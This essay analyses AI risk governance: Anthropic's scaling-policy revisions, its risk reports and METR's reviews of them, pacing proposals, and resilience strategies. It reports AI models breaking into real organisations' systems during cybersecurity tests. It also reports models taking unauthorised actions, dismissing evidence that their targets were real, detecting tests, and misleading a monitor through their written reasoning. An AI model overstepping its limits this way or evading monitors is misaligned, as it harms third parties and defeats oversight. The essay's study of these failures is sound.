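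The remaining reasons, which had little to do with evidence, were that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic quotes a RAND report that found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

In 2025 Anthropic responded to an ambiguous result by adding the protections anyway, and it could have kept doing so for as long as it was able to build them. Ambiguity alone therefore did not force it to weaken its rule. The old rule became difficult to keep because it combined that burden of proof with a need for safeguards that might not exist. A company that kept it might have had to stop while its competitors carried on.

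In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. It values the transparency of the roadmap and risk reports, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That worry is reasonable, because a fixed trigger is useful partly because it binds a company before it knows how much it would lose by stopping. Anthropic could always revise its policy, so the old triggers were less binding than they looked, but they still put some pressure on the company because breaking a clear promise is more embarrassing than giving itself a low grade.

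Anthropic has continued to change its rules, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Revising thresholds as people learn more is part of the method, but outsiders need to be able to tell whether a company moved a threshold because it was in the wrong place or because a model was about to cross it.

### Low risk, weak argument

A risk report is an argument about how much danger a model poses overall, rather than a check on whether it has passed a test. Anthropic first tried this in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

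By August 2026 the rating had risen from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they are hiding. Another concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The report claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A third claim is that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had gone unnoticed.

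METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

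A simple calculation shows how someone can accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. Suppose that, for a catastrophe to happen, a model must be misaligned and capable of causing one, and safeguards must fail to stop it. The chance of a catastrophe is then the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. The values used here are invented.

| | Misaligned | Capable | Safeguards fail | Risk |
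|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company, current model** | 2% | 1% | 40% | 0.008% |
| **Reviewer, current model** | 30% | 1% | 80% | 0.24% |
| **Company, later model** | 2% | 20% | 40% | 0.16% |
| **Reviewer, later model** | 30% | 20% | 80% | 4.8% |

If "low" means below 1%, the company and the reviewer agree about the current model. Even if the reviewer were certain that the model was misaligned and the safeguards useless, they would put the risk at only 1%. Once models become more capable, the two disagree about whether the risk is low, though neither has changed their mind about alignment or safeguards.

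The reviewers' doubt about the methods is more damaging than their doubt about any single claim, because a company's conclusion is weak evidence if the company would probably have reached it even if it were wrong. Suppose Anthropic would rate the risk "low" 95% of the time if it were low, and 80% of the time if it were high. A reader who initially saw a 10% chance that the risk was high should lower that estimate only to 8.6% after reading the rating.

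The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reviews of another danger, AI that automates AI research, followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of this risk as "very low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning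 threshold.

Those two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But the threshold was hard to apply. Anthropic had clarified in April that it referred to AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, rather than doubling researchers' productivity. METR estimated that the rate of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October, with a range that included values both above and below the threshold.

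The safeguards that a trigger sets off can also fail. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time, and revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk for the worse. During those months, anyone checking whether the company had followed its rule would have found the right safeguard listed, despite the gap.

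### Tests that were not isolated

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can attack computer systems by having it attack practice targets. Anthropic switches off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, because they would hide what the model can do. This is safe as long as the model can reach only the practice targets.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth incident. An outside partner had built all the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

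A decision table for these tests would have had no column for "the model attacks a real company." The planners had assumed that the tests were isolated, so the worst possible result appeared to be a failed exercise, and they never weighed the evidence on whether a real attack was likely. A more careful estimate of how often models misbehave in isolated tests would not have revealed the problem.

Anthropic's first investigation relied on the same kind of assumption. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the company had searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of tests that were also connected, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found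 no other incident as serious.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and too willing to cause harm to finish a task. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. Better isolation would have prevented the incidents but would not have corrected this behaviour.

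One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to misclassify the environment as simulated. This matters for any estimate that relies on several layers of protection. If two safeguards each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, one attack in a hundred gets past both. That figure can rise to as many as one in ten if the same error causes both to fail.

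In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, but the planners misjudged what the model would do with it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic has since added tests modelled on its own incidents, strengthened its monitoring and set requirements for outside partners. It says its earlier tests "did not anticipate" these cases and that other gaps probably remain. Its August report, published about two weeks after the first disclosure, made eight claims, including that its threat modelling was sufficient. That claim is the hardest to support, because the company cannot examine dangers missing from its list the way it can examine those on it.

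### Numbers or thresholds

Some of these judgements could be numbers instead of words. One method is a causal model, which breaks a disaster into steps, estimates each one, and multiplies. Suppose analysts think that two groups a year will seriously try to use an AI model for a mass attack. They give each group a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, and a 1% chance of then succeeding because of the model's help. A successful attack would kill 10,000 people:

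2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 20 expected deaths a year

These inputs are also invented, and real analysts would be unsure of all of them. Suppose each could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the error in the product is a factor of about:

5^√4 = 25

The answer is then between 0.8 and 500 deaths a year. If all four errors are in the same direction, perhaps because the same pessimistic experts supplied every input, the combined error is a factor of 5⁴ = 625, and the top of the range is 12,500 deaths a year.

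Suppose a perfect trial measured exactly how much the model helps an attacker, the step that developers spend most effort on. Three uncertain inputs would remain, and the error would fall only from a factor of 25 to a factor of 16. Testing a model therefore can't do much to settle how dangerous its release would be, because the tests don't measure how many people want to attack or how well they would handle the practical work.

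Nuclear engineers have used causal models for much longer, with the advantage of records of how often pumps and valves fail. The 1970s government report on reactor accidents multiplied the chances of failures along many possible chains of events, but its estimate turned out less accurate than the insurers' cruder one. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it could not tell whether the report's probabilities were too high or too low, and that the report had greatly understated their margins of error.

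Analysts can also skip the steps and ask experts for the final probability. This avoids multiplying errors and lets experts consider dangers missing from the model. But when experts differ as widely as they did in the 2022 tournament, nobody can see what they disagree about. With a causal model, a reader who accepts everything except the 10% for the safeguards can change that figure and recalculate the final probability.

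Anthropic could not have used either method to determine with any confidence whether the risk from Claude Opus 4 was acceptable, but a threshold has advantages. It concerns the one step that the developer can test, and people can agree to act on it without agreeing about the other steps. It also lets a company prepare safeguards in advance, whereas a calculation finished shortly before a release is easy to adjust until the model passes.

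But a threshold can rest on estimates that readers don't see. Anthropic's limits of 2.8 and 5 times came from an analysis of the threat, and someone who thought attackers were ten times as common would presumably have set them lower. Publishing the analysis, with ranges for its estimates, would let outsiders judge whether the limits were right. Some details about weapons would have to stay secret, but that concern applies less to misalignment.

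In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that calls for outside experts to "verify" or "audit" companies' safety claims are premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. She finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

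Her argument counts against confident use of words like "low" as much as it does against precise probabilities. In the invented example, the company and the reviewer both called the current model's risk low, although the reviewer's estimate was 30 times the company's. If they had given numbers, even very rough ones, they would have discovered the disagreement before the later model arrived.

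## Slowing development or building resilience while evidence is incomplete

Governments have to decide whether all AI developers should slow down while the evidence is still incomplete, much as a company that doubts its own tests has to decide whether to hold back one model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

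More time won't necessarily produce the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Even a clear test result doesn't establish how often people will use a model to carry out attacks.

### What a pause is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Arrow and Fisher considered a proposal to develop a wild area. People who preserve the land can still develop it later, but they can't restore it once it is developed. Preserving it therefore lets them use whatever they learn in the meantime. A planner who ignores this will build too often, even if he isn't averse to risk.

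In the release decision, full release pays 100 if the model is benign and −200 if it is harmful, staged release pays 70 or −40, and withholding pays 20 or 10. If the chance of harm is 0.1, the best immediate choice is full release, with an expected payoff of 70. If the company could learn the truth first, it would release a benign model and withhold a harmful one:

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91

A pause that revealed the truth would therefore be worth up to 21. If the chance of harm is 0.3, the best immediate choice is staged release, which has an expected value of 37. Learning the truth first raises the expected value to 73, so the pause is worth up to 36. The pause's value peaks at 40 when the chance of harm is 0.5 and falls to zero for anyone who is already certain either way.

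A pause that has only a chance q of revealing the truth is worth q times as much as one that is certain to reveal it. At a 0.3 chance of harm, a pause with a one in four chance of revealing the truth is worth 9.

These figures leave out what the pause costs. If the delay loses 5 units of benefit, the pause needs at least a 14% chance of revealing the truth to be worthwhile. Rivals can make it much more expensive. In the earlier example of a rival that publishes a similar model without safeguards, the company gets −150 if it has withheld its own model and −50 if it has begun a staged release. Being caught in the middle of a pause therefore costs 100. If r is the chance of that happening, the net value of the pause at a 0.3 chance of harm is:

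(1 − r) × q × 36 − r × 100

If q is one half, the pause is a mistake when r is above about 15%. Even a pause that is certain to reveal the truth is a mistake when r is above about 26%. If the rivals pause too, r falls towards zero, which is why people who favour slowing down work so hard on agreements.

Some evidence comes only from using a system. Suppose the company spends the first tenth of the period either pausing or running a staged release, learns the truth, and then picks the best option for the rest.

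| At a 0.3 chance of harm | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| **Choose now and learn nothing** | 37 |
| **Pause, then choose** | 67.4 |
| **Stage the release, then choose, if damage builds up gradually** | 69.4 |
| **Stage the release, then choose, if all the damage comes at the start** | 58.6 |

If damage builds up gradually, the staged release is slightly better than the pause, because customers benefit while the company learns, and the company may learn more. But if attackers can do all their damage in the first few weeks, a staged release could let that damage happen before the company learns enough to prevent it.

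Arrow and Fisher's argument favoured waiting because only one of the two options was irreversible. In AI, delay can also have irreversible effects. Patients may die before a cure arrives, and a country that loses its lead may not regain it. A badly designed law can also be very hard to repeal.

### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks slowing AI development would be more useful now than in 2023. He thought the pause people called for that year made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares trying to learn about alignment from the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that spending even an extra year or two on alignment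 could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei had changed his mind by September 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development instead of stopping it. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also argues that stopping would give up enormous benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

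Amodei proposes a law with five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
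- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- An agency would hold back models that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

Parekh notes that the power to block training comes close to requiring a licence to train and would apply even without an imminent danger.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. The wait limits the pace of development because it does not shrink as AI gets faster. If a company could train each new generation almost instantly with the help of the last, a 60-day wait would still hold it to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. If each generation took a year to train, the wait would matter much less. Nobody has to predict how fast AI will improve itself, because the rule has the most effect if that happens quickly.

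The rule requires someone to judge which models are much more capable. A company could release many small improvements, none large enough to count on its own, and an agency would have to add them up. Time horizons and benchmark scores would help, but they have become less reliable for the most capable models.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay helped it move people to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't separate serious issues from minor ones, but the work partly answers the old question of what anyone would do with the time. A pause can be useful even if nobody learns whether a model is dangerous,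 because people can use it to improve their defences.

### Too slow, too fast or too vague

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is absurdly small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop the car rather than slow down a little. If six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, waits of 14 days would delay that by:

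6 × 14 = 84 days

The same calculation for waits of 60 to 90 days gives 360 to 540 days, around the lower end of the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for. His reasoning therefore supports the longer wait much better than the one Anthropic adopted. Both totals are probably too high, because a company can keep doing research with its previous model while it waits.

Häggström objects most to Amodei making the longer wait depend on competitors doing the same. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, unconditionally. If he is right about where development leads, withholding the model is already the best choice, whatever a pause might teach. For someone less certain, much depends on whether competitors would carry on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's defence that six weeks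 is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also wants more caution. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that careful engineering and moderate caution can make AI safe. The criticism is fair, because the case for slowing down instead of stopping depends on that claim. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards mostly work for today's systems, but that is limited evidence about much more capable ones.

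Some signs suggest that competitors might agree to slow down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace" until companies share a safety standard. OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training its most capable models in September. It also called for shared limits on AI's capabilities, which companies would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. But, as Parekh observes, it didn't specify a waiting period or say who would enforce the limits.

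Twelve days before Amodei's second essay, *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) complained that nobody knew what "pacing" meant. Leicht prefers pacing to a pause, because stopping and then resuming from a worse position seems like a blunder. But he warns that politicians will adopt a flawed version after the next scare if nobody works out the details in advance. Amodei has now supplied a number of days, but the harder details are still missing, above all for agreements between countries. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also says the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice.

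Opponents of strong regulation assume that AI's benefits are large and fairly certain, that the catastrophes are speculative, and that competitors won't wait. Delaying AI could sacrifice considerable growth. In Sytsma's model, getting self-copying AI agents one year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the median run. At that rate, a 75-day delay would cost about 12% of a year's GDP, and six such delays about 74%.

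If avoiding a catastrophe were worth 100 years of GDP (an invented figure), six waits would have to reduce its probability by at least 0.74 percentage points to justify their cost. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI, so by their estimate the waits would not be worth it even if they removed all the risk. The AI experts' median was 3%, so by their estimate removing a quarter of the risk would be enough. The disagreement between the two groups does affect this decision, which is hard to make without their probabilities, even though they are unreliable.

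Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that a federal AI law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws. Londono thinks a patchwork of state rules is expensive, confusing and self-defeating. Amodei instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Londono has a good point about cost, since a company can't easily train a separate model for each state. But when nobody knows which rules work, a single law that overrides state laws makes it harder to recover from a mistake.

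Competition with China can be used to argue both for and against slowing development. If China is far behind, the United States has time to wait. This is roughly Amodei's view, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to keep the gap wide. If China is close, a pause risks losing the lead, but continuing at full speed would secure only a small one.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments can hold back dangerous AI abilities for long. In an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, they contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which governments could partly control because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Even that control took decades of diplomacy, constant investment and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no such bottleneck, because developers everywhere know the main techniques and openly available models are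 only months behind the best.

A government that seriously tried to keep an AI capability from spreading would need to license models and restrict open weights, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the government's demands to grow as AI improves. They call such interventions "extraordinary". An intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens toolmakers for what attackers do, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Amodei's plan does the first two but not the third, because he is asking Congress to pass a law with a defined procedure.

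Advocates of resilience would rather invest in the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it than slow AI development. Their main precedent is computer security. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The American government also once restricted encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals. It later gave up, and encryption now protects online banking.

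The precedent is helpful but incomplete. Finding a flaw used to be only one step, and an attacker still needed the skill to exploit it. In 2026, AI models also carried out the later steps, breaking into real companies' systems during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended. They want the government to fund AI-assisted security testing there and rewards for people who report flaws.

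Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a useful way to find such measures, which is to ask where each would interrupt the harm. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to staff at an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its designs. The company could make staff contact details harder to find, so the attempt is less likely. It could train staff to recognise fake emails and let very few people open sensitive files, so the attempt is more likely to fail. It could also keep false documents on its servers, so a successful theft does less damage.

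"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" predicts that limits on AI itself will become less effective as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The paper presents adapting society to AI as a complement to such limits, not a replacement.

In the release decision, resilience reduces the loss if the model is harmful. If software makers repaired flaws faster, and this cut the loss from a staged release of a harmful model from 40 to 10, the gain of 30 would be worth 9 at a 0.3 chance of harm and 3 at a 0.1 chance. Unlike a pause, resilience helps even if nobody learns anything new. But people have to pay for it even if the model is benign, so someone who thinks harm is very unlikely may still refuse. Measures that also protect against ordinary hackers or natural epidemics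 avoid this problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly recommend measures of that kind.

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, recommend that governments focus less on predicting harm and more on reducing vulnerabilities, stopping harm from spreading, and keeping the capacity to adapt. Keeping the capacity to adapt is close to Arrow and Fisher's reason for preserving the land. A commitment to resilience does not by itself settle whether to slow down, because this aim could justify either passing a law that regulators can easily revise or delaying the release of a model's weights, which nobody can recall once they are out.

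### The reply from AI 2027's authors

Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team's reply that July, disputed the claim that AI's effects would have to arrive gradually. It argued that AI that did AI research could improve much faster than earlier technologies, and that people were already using AI for sensitive work without waiting for institutions to catch up. It also objected to setting a danger aside because it is speculative, since it may be too late to prepare once the danger is clear.

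This reply is strongest against forms of resilience that depend on learning from harm. People made roads and computer networks safer over decades by learning from many accidents and attacks, none of which ended the process. If AI went from modest to extreme abilities within a year or two, there might be no series of moderate accidents to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay hardly addresses this, because it is mainly about people misusing AI, whereas Amodei and *AI 2027* also warn about losing control of it.

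Later in 2025 the two sides published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that today's AI is a normal technology, but that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be if it arrived soon. They also agreed that AI companies should be more transparent and that governments should get better at tracking what they do. Much of their dispute is therefore about how likely it is that AI this capable will arrive soon.

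Evidence from 2026 supports both sides on different points. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which favours *AI 2027*. In May, though, Narayanan and Kapoor could still point to average economic growth and unemployment below 5%, as one would expect if most organisations adopt AI slowly. Both sides could be right, which would be bad for resilience because a few companies would be increasing AI's abilities quickly while hospitals and power companies improved their defences slowly.

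### Riding it out

Two papers from RAND apply resilience to competition between countries. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that the United States and its rivals will race recklessly because each believes that the first to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their "Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could keep its options open and avoid disaster whoever got ahead. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

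One strategy for resilience, in which a country builds defences against its rivals' AI, draws on the Cold War, when each superpower built nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and so had less reason to strike first. The strategy is attractive under deep uncertainty because it doesn't require anyone to know when AGI will arrive or who will build it. But a rival may be unable to tell a programme for countering its weapons from preparations to attack, and may speed up its own AI development in response. The strategy also doesn't protect a country against losing control of its own AI.

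Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience can also make a country richer. He expects accidents with AI to become a normal part of life, so what matters is how much benefit remains after paying for them. Imagine that one country adopts advanced AI now, gains 100 a year and loses 40 to accidents and misuse. Another starts two years later, gains the same but loses only 20. The second country catches up after eight years:

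60 × 8 = 80 × 6 = 480

This gives a government that cares only about competition a reason to pay for safety. Jackson deliberately focuses on futures between abundance and catastrophe, which is reasonable for economic planning. The argument does not apply to a catastrophe from which neither country recovers.

### Does resilience help in every future?

Only some resilience measures can win everyone's support, whatever they believe about AI, although people who recommend resilience often present it as if all of them could.

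| Measure | If harm is gradual and repairable | If harm is fast or irreversible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding and fixing software flaws** | Helps | Helps if defenders finish before the attack | Skilled staff, especially in small organisations |
| **Screening orders for synthetic DNA** | Helps | Can prevent an attack, but cannot contain one | Checks and delays for laboratories |
| **Backup systems for power and hospitals** | Help | Keep people alive during an attack or a shutdown | Equipment that stands idle most of the time |
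| **Sharing reports of incidents** | Helps everyone avoid repeats | Too late for the first disaster | Companies must admit failures |
| **Compensation and repair** | Help | Of little use after mass deaths | Small until something happens |
| **Evaluators inside AI companies** | Build up a record of failures | May give the only early warning | Outsiders see trade secrets |

Measures that prevent or limit harm are useful in more futures than measures that repair it afterwards. None of these measures would help much against an AI system that could find new weaknesses faster than people could fix them. People would have to prevent such a system from being built or keep it under control.

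*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is more optimistic. It treats resilience as highly tractable, whereas slowing AI is politically contentious and solving alignment may not be technically possible in time. It recommends preparing both for harm from AI and for the harm governments might cause by shutting down critical infrastructure in an emergency.

This preparation would make drastic action easier to justify, because a government that can shut systems down without hurting many people doesn't have to be as sure that they are dangerous. In the release decision, an emergency shutdown had a value of −50 in the benign state and 60 in the harmful one, so it was the best option only if the chance of harm was above 58%. If backup systems reduced the loss from a false alarm from 50 to 10, a shutdown would be the best option above 44%.

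Slowing development can also make resilience more effective. Suppose attackers will get a new ability in six months, and defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every three months. A quarter of the flaws will be left when the attackers get the ability, and delaying it by another three months would reduce that to an eighth. If defenders needed two years to repair half, 84% of the flaws would be left after six months and 77% after nine. A delay of a few months therefore helps more when defenders are quick. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, if governments did it well.

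Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work for AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers resilience especially necessary where prevention is difficult, but reports gaps in how people carry out incident response plans. It suggests pooling reports of AI failures, as Allen does in the case of insurance.

Building resilience takes money and cooperation from far more people than halting the AI industry would. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this is probably why governments have neglected it. A president can restrict a few AI companies by order, whereas protecting thousands of hospitals and small utilities requires legislation, funding and agencies that work well together. Narayanan and Kapoor think improving ordinary government is worth the effort because it will also be needed to handle the next dangerous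 technology. But the improvements could easily take longer than the 6 to 12 months within which Amodei fears a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.
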